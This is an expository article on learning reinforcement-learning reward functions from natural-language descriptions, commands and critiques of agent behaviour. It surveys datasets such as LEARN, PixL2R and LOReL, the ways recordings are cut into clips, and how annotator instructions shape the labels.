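# Learning reward functions from natural-language descriptions of agent behaviour

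## What it means to learn a reward from descriptions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that earn more reward. The reward function computes this number, and a programmer usually writes that function by hand. Researchers have also tried to learn the reward function from language. People watch recordings of an agent and describe in writing what they see, and a model trained on the recordings and descriptions then computes the reward.

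*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) takes an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent has to cross part of a room with a skull in the way, and the task description is "Jump over the skull while going to the left". The state is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the agent's character and the skull. An action is one of 18 joystick moves, such as left, jump or jump-left. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and a trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions over one stretch of play.

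The aim of learning has a standard form, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The game fixes the states, the actions and the results of those actions, but somebody has to supply $R$.

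### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

The easiest reward to write for the skull scene is 1 when the figure reaches the goal position and 0 at every other moment. Goyal and colleagues set up all 15 of their test tasks this way. This sparse reward is accurate about the goal but slow to learn from, because every attempt scores zero until the agent happens to complete the whole sequence. With 18 actions, there are about 3.6 trillion different sequences of just ten moves. Many of them have the same result on screen, but random play still has a large number of possibilities to explore.

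A dense reward gives the agent feedback before it reaches the goal. Yu and colleagues describe a common choice for tasks with a known goal, the negative distance to that goal. In the skull scene, this reward would favour walking left into the skull. A programmer could add a penalty for touching the skull, but the agent might then learn to stand still at a safe distance. A bonus for jumping could teach it to hop on the spot.

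Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* why this kind of patching goes wrong so often. The designer writes a reward with particular scenarios in mind, but an agent exploring a large environment ends up in others, where the same reward can be counterproductive. Adding a term is also risky, because the terms compete and their effects build up over time in ways that are hard to foresee. Roy adds that a reward function must both let the agent learn efficiently and lead it to the behaviour its designer intended, and that these aims often conflict.

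The case for learning rewards from people is that rating a solution takes less expertise than producing one. Someone who could not write a reward function for the skull scene can still see whether the figure cleared the skull. People can also demonstrate a task, but they have to be able to do it, and several reward functions can explain the same demonstration. Writing a sentence requires neither programming nor skill at the game, so Goyal and colleagues expect it to suit non-experts.

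### Commands, descriptions and critiques

A clip is a short video segment cut from a trajectory. Suppose that in one clip the figure walks left, jumps over the skull and lands on the far side. Three different sentences could go with it. Before the clip began, a person might have given the command "Jump over the skull while going to the left". Afterwards, an annotator might write a description, "It jumped over the skull while going left", or a critique, "Good jump, but you should have gone down the ladder first."

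The command is evidence that the speaker prefers trajectories that fit it to trajectories that do not. This evidence is the same whether the agent succeeds or fails. The command is an incomplete description of what the speaker wants, because it does not specify whether losing a life on the way matters or how long the crossing may take.

The description is evidence that a certain sentence fits a certain stretch of behaviour. With enough such pairs, a model can learn what "skull", "jump" and "left" look like on the screen. But the description is not evidence of the behaviour's value, because it would be just as true if the player had been meant to fetch a key on the right. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* for their training data, in which each sentence describes how two robot trajectories differ.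 "Move faster" is a correct label whenever the second trajectory is the faster one, even if the users want the robot to go slowly.

Descriptions of behaviour can train a function $f(\tau, l)$ that estimates how well sentence $l$ fits trajectory $\tau$. This function gives a reward only once someone picks a sentence $l^*$ for the behaviour they want and sets $R(\tau) = f(\tau, l^*)$. The reward therefore depends on both the word meanings learned from the annotators' descriptions and the user's choice of $l^*$. Either can be wrong on its own. The model may misinterpret "jump", or it may interpret the word correctly when the user has asked for the wrong thing.

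A critique needs no $l^*$ because it already contains a judgement of value. "Good jump" raises the value of one part of the clip, and the remark about the ladder concerns states the agent never visited. But a critique applies to the goal the critic had in mind. If the task changes to fetching the key, the old critiques may mislead, while the old descriptions are still true and can be used with a new command.

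A sentence's grammar is a poor guide to whether it describes behaviour or commands it. Goyal and colleagues collected sentences from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for small paid tasks. The workers watched a clip and wrote what they would tell a friend so that the friend would play as in the clip. The results look like commands ("go left jumping once"), but as evidence they are descriptions, because the workers wrote them after the behaviour and to fit it. Critiques can also be ambiguous. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) give the example "to the left of the lamp is good", which may approve of a step the agent took or suggest its next one.

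The word "description" has a second use in this literature. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) divides feedback into evaluative ("Good job"), imperative ("You should have gone to the living room") and descriptive ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen"), where descriptive feedback describes what the speaker values. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a description is a statement about the reward function, for instance that blue mushrooms are worth −2, and the paper explicitly distinguishes it from language about an agent's behaviour. Such statements are evaluations, closer to critiques than to accounts of what happened in a clip.

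In the 2020 experiment, people could word their feedback however they liked. In each of 104 pairs, one player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages between rounds. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback as Sumers and colleagues define it in 34%, and imperative feedback in only 6%. They attribute the low rate of imperatives to the task, because explaining the best route was harder than naming the good shapes. Their scheme had no category for neutral accounts of what the robot did, so we can't tell from these figures how often teachers wrote them. Teachers probably did so rarely, and a project that needs such accounts probably has to ask for them.

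### From recordings to a trained agent

Researchers start with recorded behaviour from human players or an agent. They cut the trajectories into clips short enough to describe in one sentence, and crowd workers write a sentence for each clip. Researchers then use the clips and sentences to train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour and replaces a hand-written reward. A reward model that estimates whether a piece of behaviour matches a sentence is called a relatedness model. Training one also requires mismatched examples, which researchers can easily make by pairing a clip with a sentence written for another clip.

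In the last step, the reward model scores behaviour that no annotator has seen. A user gives a command, the agent acts, and the model's score becomes the agent's reward, either alone or added to the game's sparse reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to increase that reward. If a model of the environment is available, a planner can instead search for actions that lead to a high score.

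When the descriptions are critiques, the steps usually form a loop, because a critique concerns the agent's current behaviour. The method of Martín-Urcelay and colleagues runs the current policy, collects a comment on the resulting trajectory, updates the reward model and then the policy, and starts again.

### A sentence against a pairwise preference

The best-known alternative to sentences is the pairwise preference. An annotator watches two trajectories and picks the better one, without giving a reason. The answer has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, a limit that both Yang and colleagues and Martín-Urcelay and colleagues hold against the method. If the learner already expects the annotator to pick the first trajectory with probability $p$, the answer is worth on average

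$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches 1 only at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.9$ it is about 0.47, so comparisons with a fairly obvious answer add little.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed or distance to an obstacle, written $\theta^\top \phi(\tau)$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a preference for trajectory A over trajectory B as removing every set of weights $\theta$ for which $\theta^\top \phi(\tau_A) < \theta^\top \phi(\tau_B)$. The bit from one comparison therefore divides the space of possible rewards in two and rules out one side. If the figure jumps over the skull in trajectory A and runs into it in trajectory B, a preference for A fits a reward for staying alive, for jumping or for getting further left, and only more comparisons can separate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) links this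 scarcity of information to causal confusion, where a reward model assigns reward to the wrong feature or to noise.

A sentence can carry more information than a preference, but how much more is hard to determine. Yang and colleagues wrote 629 sentences for one simulated robot. If all were equally likely, choosing one would convey $\log_2 629$, or about 9.3 bits. But the sentences are rewordings of changes in five features, such as the height of the arm or its speed, so they have only about ten distinct meanings. Choosing among those conveys about 3.3 bits, which is still several times what a preference can give.

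A description may hold many bits about what happened and none about whether anyone wanted it, while the one bit in a preference is entirely about value. Counting bits therefore clearly favours language only when the description evaluates the behaviour. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accounting to training language models. It places written feedback, by which it means critique, between the single bit of a preference or a right-or-wrong reward and the full demonstration, which is informative but costly.

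### From hand-built formulas to pre-trained models

Early systems translated commands into formulas. Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision*, work they first presented in 2017, trained a semantic parser, a program that turns a sentence into a logical expression. The setting was a simulated home with three rooms and a few movable objects. For "go to the chair" the expression is

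$$\text{near}(\text{the}(\lambda x.\,\text{agent}(x)),\ \text{the}(\lambda y.\,\text{red}(y) \wedge \text{chair}(y)))$$

which is true in any state where the agent stands near the object that is both red and a chair. The reward is 1 in such a state and 0 elsewhere. Williams and colleagues programmed the building blocks themselves, including tests for colour and object type and four spatial relations, and the parser learned how words map onto them.

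Earlier parsers of this family needed a complete reward function written out for every training command. Williams and colleagues instead showed crowd workers three pairs of images, each of a room before and after a task, and had them write one command that would produce the change in all three. During training, a candidate formula counted as valid if it was false in every "before" state and true in every "after" state. The parser in effect learned from descriptions in the form of commands, a few years before the Atari work.

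The method performed worse with poor labels. Of 2,211 commands, 174 were vague or wrong, often because the worker seemed to have looked at only one of the three image pairs. With these commands removed, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) rose from 0.64 to 0.82, although part of the gain may come from the test set, which the researchers had also cleaned. Using one image pair per command instead of three lowered the score to 0.71, because a single example can fit the wrong formula. For example, if the robot moves near the block and happens to enter the blue room, a formula about the blue room passes the check.

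Even a correct formula could produce behaviour the speaker did not intend. When the physical robot was told to get to the right of a block, it pushed the block aside until the block was on its left, because that plan scored better than going round. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a reward on end states cannot express "walk carefully along the river". Such a reward also could not fully express the skull command, because the figure's final position does not show whether it jumped.

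From 2018, researchers began to replace the hand-built predicates with neural networks trained on both behaviour and text. Bahdanau and colleagues trained a network to distinguish instructions paired with states that satisfy them from instructions paired with states the current policy reached. They trained the policy at the same time, using the network's output as its reward. Goyal and colleagues instead trained their model, LEARN, on recorded trajectories paired with crowd-written sentences before reinforcement learning started. This helps when interaction with the environment is limited, but somebody has to collect the pairs.

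Pre-trained models have since taken over much of that work. Yu and colleagues survey research from 2022 onwards in which vision-language models, which learn from images or video together with text, score how closely the agent's situation matches a written task. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use large language models to translate free-form comments into training labels. People still supply judgements in some of the newest systems. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons of trajectories to scale up general-purpose reward models for robots. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators compare two full trajectories along axes they can name in their own words.

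## Choosing behaviour and cutting it into clips

A relatedness model can learn what "fall off the ladder" looks like only if some clip shows a fall and somebody describes that clip. Researchers therefore determine much of what the model can learn before annotation begins, when they choose whose behaviour to record, how to cut it into clips and which annotators see which clips.

### Whose behaviour to record

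For LEARN, Goyal and colleagues used 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, about 183,000 frames in total. The recordings came from a public collection that Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues built by letting volunteers play in a web browser (*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, 2017). The volunteers varied a lot in skill, and their scores in this game range from 100 to 27,900. Most of them presumably missed jumps and lost lives, which gives annotators some failures to describe.

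The collection lacks the worst games, though, because Kurin and colleagues deleted every game with a final score of zero. They wanted to remove visitors who had only opened and closed the application, but this also removed anyone who played in earnest and died before scoring. A policy that picks its moves at random averaged zero in Montezuma's Revenge, and an untrained agent plays much like that, so LEARN's model learned only from players who did better than the agent does when it starts. The 20 recordings also average about 9,150 frames, while the 668 Montezuma's Revenge games in the 2017 release average about 4,070. Players in longer games probably survived longer, so the sample may lean towards competent play even within this collection.

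In *PixL2R* (2020), a year after LEARN, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney switched to a simulated robot arm and recorded only successes. They used 13 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as turning a faucet or opening a window. For each task they made 100 scenarios by placing the relevant object and a varying number of others at random positions on a table. They trained a separate policy for each of the 1,300 scenarios and recorded one video of the robot completing the task, with a median length of 131 frames. Training those policies required the dense rewards that Meta-World's designers had written by hand, which learned rewards are meant to replace. Goyal and colleagues point out that human demonstrations would have worked as well.

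No video in this set shows an arm that stops short of the button or slides off the faucet. Mismatched pairs, such as a window-opening video with a sentence about a faucet, help the reward function distinguish one task from another, but they do little to help it distinguish finishing a task from almost finishing it, which an agent will often do while it is still learning.

At the other extreme, *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) presents LOReL, a method that used 3,000 episodes (single attempts of fixed length, here 50 time steps) from a real robot arm at a desk with drawers and a cabinet. The episodes came from the robot's replay buffer, the store of past attempts from which a reinforcement learning algorithm learns, so they include nearly random movements as well as completed tasks. Crowd workers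 described each episode twice. For almost half of the episodes, they reported that the robot did nothing or that they could not tell what it was doing. The researchers dropped these episodes, leaving 1,600.

Idle clips waste annotators' time and can harm training if they are kept. When Nair and colleagues kept them, the robot's average success over five tasks fell from 66% to 26%, with ten trials per task. They suggest that "do nothing" examples crowded out the rarer instructions in training. A simulated version of the experiment, in which about 20% of episodes were idle, worked without removing them, so the harm seems to depend on the proportion of idle clips.

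A robot that is still learning has the advantage of producing near misses. "Grasp next to the marker" (25 times) and "grasp next to the stapler" (21 times) are among the 25 most frequent sentences in the cleaned data. A well-trained policy would hardly ever produce such clips, but a model could learn from them that closing the gripper beside a marker does not count as grasping it.

### Fixed windows and whole episodes

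A recording of a game that lasts several minutes has no natural clips in it. The LEARN researchers cut theirs into 2,708 clips of three seconds at equal spacing, with each clip overlapping the next. How often each moment appears depends on the frame rate. Kurin and colleagues give 60 frames per second with no frames skipped, and *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020) reports the same rate for the collection, so three seconds should be 180 frames. However, Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reused LEARN's data and count 150 frames per clip, which would be 2.5 seconds. The average number of clips that contain a given frame is therefore

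$$\frac{2708 \times 180}{183{,}000} \approx 2.7 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{2708 \times 150}{183{,}000} \approx 2.2$$

A new clip starts about every 68 frames, or 1.1 seconds. The whole set has 6,870 descriptions, so roughly six sentences cover each moment of play.

Because the clips overlap, a short event appears whole in at least one of them. If a clip lasts $L$ seconds and a new clip starts every $s$ seconds, some clip is certain to contain the whole of an event lasting $d$ seconds as long as $d \le L - s$. For three-second clips at LEARN's spacing, this covers events of up to about 1.9 seconds. If the clips were laid end to end instead, a one-second jump would cross a clip boundary a third of the time, and no clip would then show the whole jump.

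But overlap does nothing to reduce the share of clips that show only part of an event. On average, $(L-d)/s$ clips contain the event whole and $2d/s$ contain a piece of it, so the share with only a piece is

$$\frac{2d}{L+d}$$

The share does not depend on the spacing $s$. For a one-second jump and three-second clips it is one half, although some of those clips miss only a few frames of the jump. Six-second clips would reduce it to 29%, but a player can do several things in six seconds, and the description then has to cover all of them.

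If a clip ends while the figure is in the air above the skull, the annotator can't see whether it lands safely. An annotator who assumes it does writes "jump over the skull", and the model is trained to match that phrase to a jump after which the figure may have died. Writing only "jump left" would be accurate, but it leaves out clearing the skull, which is the part that matters for the reward.

*PixL2R* offers some evidence that cut-off behaviour is hard to learn from. The model would later have to score an agent in the middle of an attempt, so Goyal and colleagues also trained it on videos cut off at random points. In preliminary experiments, a model trained only on complete videos made fewer errors on new complete videos than one trained on both kinds. They attribute this to the cut-off videos, which require the model to guess where the arm will go next. A sentence written for a whole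 action is therefore a less reliable label for part of it, but researchers still have reason to include partial behaviour, since the agent will produce it.

Whole episodes avoid the problem because they start at a reset and end at a natural stop or a time limit, but they have a weakness when the robot does more than one thing. LOReL's annotators wrote "open and close the drawer" 28 times and "open and close the left drawer" 25 times. The reward model compares an image from near the start of an episode with one from near the end, and in these episodes the drawer may look the same in both. A shorter clip ending on the open drawer would have been a usable example of opening.

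### Keeping test clips apart from training clips

Overlapping clips rule out the simplest way to test a model, which is to hold out a random sample of the clips. In LEARN's data, neighbouring clips share more than half of their frames. If a random fifth of the clips were held out for testing, about 96% of them ($1 - 0.2^2$) would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A model could then score well by recognising frames from training, without having learned what any word means.

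LEARN splits its data by room instead, using 14 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge for training and the other 10 for validation and testing. According to Cao and colleagues, the same kinds of object occur in both sets of rooms, but each room has only some of them, in its own layout. The test therefore measures how well the model handles familiar objects, such as ladders and ropes, in unfamiliar places, but not how well it handles new kinds of object.

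A weaker alternative is to split by frame, dividing each recording at some point and discarding the clips that straddle it. This keeps any frame from appearing on both sides of the split, but the same room may still appear on both. Anyone who reuses the data can check for shared frames, because the public release, prasoongoyal's *rl-learn*, names every clip by its first and last frame.

*PixL2R* uses a separate video for each scenario, so its clips don't overlap. For each task, Goyal and colleagues used 79 scenarios for training, 18 for validation and 3 for testing. They also split the sentences, keeping 3 per task for the test. All 13 tasks appear in training, so the test covers only new arrangements of objects and new wordings of known tasks. Generalising to these is easier than judging a task absent from training.

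### Letting annotators mark the events

Researchers can collect varied behaviour with little effort by letting people steer a robot without assigning them tasks. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) had operators handle whatever objects they liked on a simulated table, in long unbroken sessions that robotics researchers call play. They then picked windows of one to two seconds at random and asked untrained annotators what instruction would take the robot from the first frame to the last. Their labelled data have the same form as LEARN's, a stretch of behaviour with a sentence written afterwards, but they trained a policy to imitate the play directly, with no reward model. Annotators labelled less than 1% of the data, and the policy learned most of its movements from the rest, using the final frame as the goal instead of a sentence.

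Two years later, in *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) gave up random windows because a window may contain nothing worth describing, and because researchers have to fix its length in advance even though the results are sensitive to it. They asked annotators to watch a whole video, about ten minutes long, of an operator steering a real robot to push blocks around a board, and to find 24 behaviours in it, 12 short and 12 of medium length. The annotators marked the first and last frame of each behaviour and described it as a command. On a subset of the data, Lynch and colleagues compared these descriptions with those for random windows, and compared both with the commands that people gave the finished robot.

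| Share of sentences | Random windows | Marked events | Commands in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involve contact with an object | 86% | 91% | 89% |
| Direct the action at an object or place | 47% | 83% | 84% |
| Combine several actions | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |

Empty windows are a minor problem here, since the contact rates are close and something is nearly always moving in continuous play. The large differences are in sentences that name a target, such as "push the red star below the yellow heart", and sentences that string actions together. Both are consistent with random boundaries separating an action from its result or joining the end of one action to the start of another. The 16% presumably depends on the window length. These figures describe only the sentences and don't measure how much better a robot performs after training on marked events.

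Marking events takes annotators longer than describing random windows. Each video yielded about 18 marked behaviours, averaging 5.8 seconds each, so an annotator had to watch about 33 seconds of video per sentence, compared with one or two seconds for a random window. Lynch and colleagues found that labelling slowed their project more than robot time did, even with 16 times as many annotators as robots.

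The marked behaviours covered 18% of the recorded hours. Some of the rest may have been good material that nobody had time to label, but annotators looking for coherent behaviours also tend to skip fumbling. If that happened here, event marking leaves the same gap as in the *PixL2R* data, which contains no failed attempts. LEARN's equally spaced clips are cruder, but they include the dull and clumsy stretches.

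*Android in the Wild* (2023) later applied event marking to recordings of people using phones. Annotators see the screens and actions of a longer task and pick out at least three stretches of about two to five frames, each showing a single step such as adding an item to a cart. Recording these steps separately would be awkward because, for example, someone can only demonstrate "go to next week" with the calendar already open in the right view.

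In *HEIR* (2026), a dataset for robots that work alongside people, human annotators still mark where each subtask begins and ends. GPT-5.6 then writes each subtask's goal and how to tell that it is complete, without changing the boundaries. This example of current practice doesn't establish that people place boundaries better than a vision-language model would.

### Speaking while acting

If people describe their actions aloud as they perform them, their speech can show where to cut the video. In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) had people wear head-mounted cameras and microphones and describe household activities as they did them ("I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle"). Software transcribed the speech, and the researchers corrected its occasional mistakes and cut the video wherever the utterance changed. Each video lasted three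 to five minutes and contained 14 to 30 short demonstrations.

Tung and colleagues argue that narrating a demonstration as it happens takes much less effort than writing captions afterwards and gives more detail without overwhelming the speaker. Lynch and colleagues later ran into labelling delays, which makes the argument plausible. The order of events also helps, because people tend to demonstrate related things one after another. If a cup stands beside a bottle at the start of a segment and on top of it at the end, the early frames serve as a negative example with the same objects in view.

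Narration, however, works only when the actor is a person who can speak, so it cannot label a robot's replay buffer or an archive of silent games. The closest equivalent for games is video in which players comment on their own play, which later systems use. Narration also reflects what the speaker is trying to do, even when the attempt fails. If the cup slips off the bottle, the sentence about placing it there still describes the intention, while an annotator who watches the video later can judge only from the result. A reward model's labels should usually record the result.

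### Rare events and the dealing out of clips

Random selection keeps events in roughly the proportions of the recording, so rare events stay rare or are missed entirely. If annotators label 1% of the windows, an event that fills 50 windows has a $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%, chance of never being labelled. LEARN avoids this within its 20 recordings because its clips cover all of the play, but they still lack any event that none of those players encountered.

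The result can be uneven, as it is in LOReL's data. The two most common wordings for opening the left drawer account for 241 sentences, those for the right drawer for 95, and "open the cabinet" for 22. These counts can't fully explain how often the robot succeeded at each task. It opened the left drawer in 90% of trials and the right drawer in 40%, which could be an effect of the counts, but it reached the cabinet in 80%, although no sentence about reaching the cabinet is among the 25 most common. Each task also had only ten trials, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

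One remedy is to influence what people do during recording. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) collected only a small part of its data from free interaction between people in a simulated playroom. For the rest, one player received a prompt for the kind of instruction to give another, so that particular words and skills would appear in the proportions the researchers wanted. Players could still choose their own wording. Lynch and colleagues used looser prompts, such as "make a square shape out of the blocks", which operators could ignore, and discarded the prompts before annotation.

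The last choice is which annotator gets which clips. LOReL's two sentences per episode give some protection against a single careless worker. In *PixL2R*, each worker described five videos, each from a different task, so workers had little opportunity to reuse sentences and every task received wordings from many people. If one person had described all the faucet videos and always written "rotate" where others write "turn", the model could have learned to link "rotate" with faucets.

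Goyal and colleagues also reduced the labelling needed by reusing sentences across scenarios. Most workers mentioned only the object that the robot handled, so a sentence written for one scenario fitted the other 99 scenarios of the same task. The team collected just 520 sentences, about 40 per task. Training used roughly 32 of these and 79 scenarios per task, so nearly 33,000 matching pairs were available. Reuse depends on workers leaving out the surroundings. A sentence such as "press the button to the left of the coffee machine" would be false in many of the other scenarios, and reusing it would add false positives to the training data.

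## What annotators are asked to write

LEARN, PixL2R and LOReL all had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers watch short videos and type one sentence about each. The workers' instructions were very different, which affects the labels. A worker who sees a robot miss a marker may report a grasp under one set of instructions and a miss under another. All three tasks asked only for descriptions. People who write critiques need other guidance because they also have to judge the behaviour.

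### The tasks as a worker meets them

For LEARN, Goyal and colleagues first had each worker watch one to two minutes of a recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge. They then asked what the worker would tell a friend who had to play as shown in a clip, and gave two example clips, each with a possible answer: "Go slightly to the right and climb down the ladder" and "Jump once while going left". The worker then wrote one description for each of six clips. Three workers described each clip.

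The PixL2R task started with instructions and an example video with a possible description. Workers then watched another video and picked the right description from four options. Only those who passed this short test went on to describe a set of five videos. Goyal and colleagues collected 520 sentences.

The most detailed instructions are the ones Nair and colleagues wrote for LOReL. Workers saw the real robot from three camera angles and had to summarise its behaviour as a command, such as "pick up the stapler", not "picking up the stapler". The command had to name something the robot had completed. If the robot tried to pick up a marker and narrowly failed, the worker was to write "Reach to the marker" or "Grasp next to the marker". If it completed no task, suitable answers were "Do nothing" and "Wave the arm in the air". Workers entered a separate reply if they could not see the robot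 or tell what it was doing. Nair and colleagues collected 6,000 sentences, two per episode, with 1,699 different wordings.

### Commands and free wording

Researchers ask for commands so that the training sentences have the same form as the commands the trained model will later have to score. A matching form matters most for a model that learns its vocabulary from scratch. PixL2R's model starts with a separate entry for every word and no information that "press" and "pressing" are related, so it has to learn both from the videos. In 26 sample sentences that Goyal and colleagues print, PixL2R's annotators wrote 22 commands and 4 sentences that begin with a participle. One task has both "Press the button" and "Pressing the button". With only about 32 training sentences per task, each extra word form leaves fewer examples of the others.

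LOReL depends less on its grammar rule because Nair and colleagues passed every sentence through distilBERT, a small language model already trained on large amounts of text. Such a model represents "pick up" and "picking up" similarly without any training on robot data.

The LEARN question about a friend gets workers to write commands without mentioning grammar. Of the 20 randomly chosen descriptions that Goyal and colleagues print, 16 are plain commands. But the question suits only clips that show how the friend should play, so failures are awkward to describe. If the figure walks into a skull and dies, the accurate answer is "walk into the skull", which is strange advice for a friend. Some workers probably wrote what the player should have done instead. None of the 20 descriptions mentions a death or a missed jump, but their clips may not have contained any. A question such as "What happened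 in this clip?" would make failures easier to report, but somebody would then have to turn the answers into commands.

The three teams let workers choose their own words. In a simulated version of their experiment, Nair and colleagues used a template instead. A program compared the objects' positions at the start and end of each episode and assembled phrases such as "turn the faucet right", joined by "and" if several objects had moved. These labels are consistent and accurate, but the program needs the exact position of every object, which is easy to get in a simulator and hard to get on a real desk. It can also describe only the kinds of change the programmer thought of.

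LOReL, which was trained on the template phrases, did moderately worse when people gave commands in their own words. It succeeded in 56% of simulated trials with the original wording and 46% with creative rewordings from nine volunteers, such as "Spin nozzle left" for turning the faucet. When Nair and colleagues trained the same network without the pre-trained language model, success fell from 40% with the original wording to 21% with the rewordings. Free wording from annotators therefore seems less necessary when a pre-trained model can handle synonyms, at least for six simple tasks in a single simulated scene.

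Free wording also creates false negatives in training. When LOReL makes negative pairs, it treats clips with different sentences as mismatched, even if the sentences mean the same thing, such as "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer".

### Examples and background

Workers tend to reuse phrases from the instructions. The LOReL page gave seven example phrases for describing the robot's actions, and five of them are among the 25 most frequent sentences in the cleaned data, with 277 uses in total. Part of this overlap would occur without copying, because the robot often opened the left drawer and most people would describe that as "open the left drawer".

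"Grasp next to the marker" is better evidence of copying, because few people would come up with that phrase on their own. Workers used it often and also adapted it to the stapler. "Reach to" is also unusual English, and it appears 44 times with the marker and 32 times with the stapler. Workers also used phrases of their own. "Reach for the marker" was not among the examples, but it appears 70 times, more than any of the suggested phrases about markers.

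Copying is not necessarily harmful. If all workers use one phrase for a near miss, the model gets more examples of that phrase, but the data contain fewer of the other wordings that a user might choose later.

For PixL2R, Goyal and colleagues tried to keep their own vocabulary out of the answers. The example and the test showed objects that did not appear in the main videos. The simulated objects were so crude that workers might not recognise them, so the team showed a table matching each one with unlabelled pictures of the real thing. This only partly worked. One worker described the toaster task as "Pull the red box out slightly in blue square", and three of the 26 sample sentences refer only to "the object".

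A description with a vague noun, such as "rotating the object", lacks the word that this model could have used most. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly each word in six sentences affected the trained model's prediction, and the words for the main object had a large effect in all six. Verbs mattered mainly for objects that allow two actions, such as a window that can open or close.

The opening video in LEARN gave workers background on the game, since someone who sees only three seconds of an unfamiliar game may not know which figure the player controls or which objects are dangerous. One to two minutes of background for six clips, which last 18 seconds in total, adds 10 to 20 seconds of viewing time per sentence. Larger sets of clips would reduce the added time per sentence, but they would also give each worker's habits more influence on the data. Even with the background, workers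 did not always use the same names for things. For one of the test routes, one worker wrote "rope" and another "stick", apparently for the same object.

PixL2R's test probably screened out few people on its own. A worker who guessed had a one in four chance of passing, and someone who could recognise a good description might still write a poor one. But the test did make every worker look closely at one video and compare possible answers before starting.

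### How a failed grasp changes the reward

Suppose the arm moves towards a marker, closes its gripper beside it and comes away empty. A worker who follows LOReL's rule writes "grasp next to the marker" rather than "pick up the marker", which describes what the robot was trying to do.

LOReL's reward model takes an episode's first image $s_0$, a later image $s$ and a sentence $l$, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the change from $s_0$ to $s$ completes the command. Nair and colleagues train it on the assumption that each episode completes the task described in its sentence. With the first worker's sentence, two images in which the marker never leaves the desk become a positive example of picking it up. With the second worker's sentence, the same images are a positive example of grasping next to the marker. The rule can also change their training target for "pick up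 the marker" from 1 to 0, because their episode now has a different sentence and they can serve as a negative example of that command.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how closely workers have to follow the rule. Let $q$ be the share of failed grasps that workers wrongly describe as "pick up the marker", and let $f$ be the share of all descriptions that consist of this sentence. If training uses equal numbers of positive pairs and negative pairs of this kind, a model that fits the data perfectly gives a failed grasp the score

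$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,\dfrac{f}{1-f}}$$

for the command "pick up the marker". The first term in the denominator comes from the wrong descriptions, which always enter training as positives. The second comes from the correct ones, which count against the command only when the training procedure happens to combine them with it.

With $f = 0.05$, slightly more than the share of the most common sentence in LOReL's cleaned data, a failed grasp scores 0.68 if workers break the rule for one failed grasp in ten, and 0.28 if they break it for one in fifty. A few wrong positives have a large effect because the negative pairs for each command are spread over all the other episodes. The calculation is idealised, since a real network also generalises between similar images. LOReL's images are only 64 by 64 pixels, so the network may have trouble distinguishing a marker in the gripper from one beside it.

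LOReL uses the score to choose actions. The robot's planner samples 48 action sequences at a time, predicts the image each would lead to, and favours the sequences with the highest scores. If workers had described every failed grasp as "pick up the marker", closing the gripper on air would score as well as lifting the marker, so the planner would not favour lifting. A small score for near misses could conceivably help a planner that rarely finds a complete grasp, but under LOReL's rule a user can get the same guidance by first giving the command "reach the marker".

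The rule has a minor drawback. "Reach to the marker" and "Grasp next to the marker" are both acceptable descriptions of the same failed grasp, so training can use one worker's clip as a negative example for the other worker's sentence, although both sentences are true. None of the five commands that Nair and colleagues tested on the real robot involved grasping, so the case for the rule is based on how the model learns, without a direct comparison of robots trained with and without it.

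### Idle clips and unclear clips

LOReL's instructions distinguished "do nothing", which is a claim about the robot, from "I can't tell", which concerns only what the worker could see. Nair and colleagues report that workers nevertheless often wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure, which made these labels especially unreliable. Some of the clips presumably showed a robot doing something that the worker could not identify. A tick box next to the text field might have separated the two answers better than a special phrase to type.

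LEARN's workers could not mark a clip as unclear, so a confused worker had to guess or write something vague. One of the 20 printed descriptions, "using the ladder on standing", may be an example. Idleness can also be deliberate in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player sometimes has to wait for an enemy to pass, and workers wrote "wait" and "stay in place on the ladder". If LEARN had removed its idle clips, as Nair and colleagues removed theirs, the model would have lost its examples of a useful command.

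### How many people describe each clip

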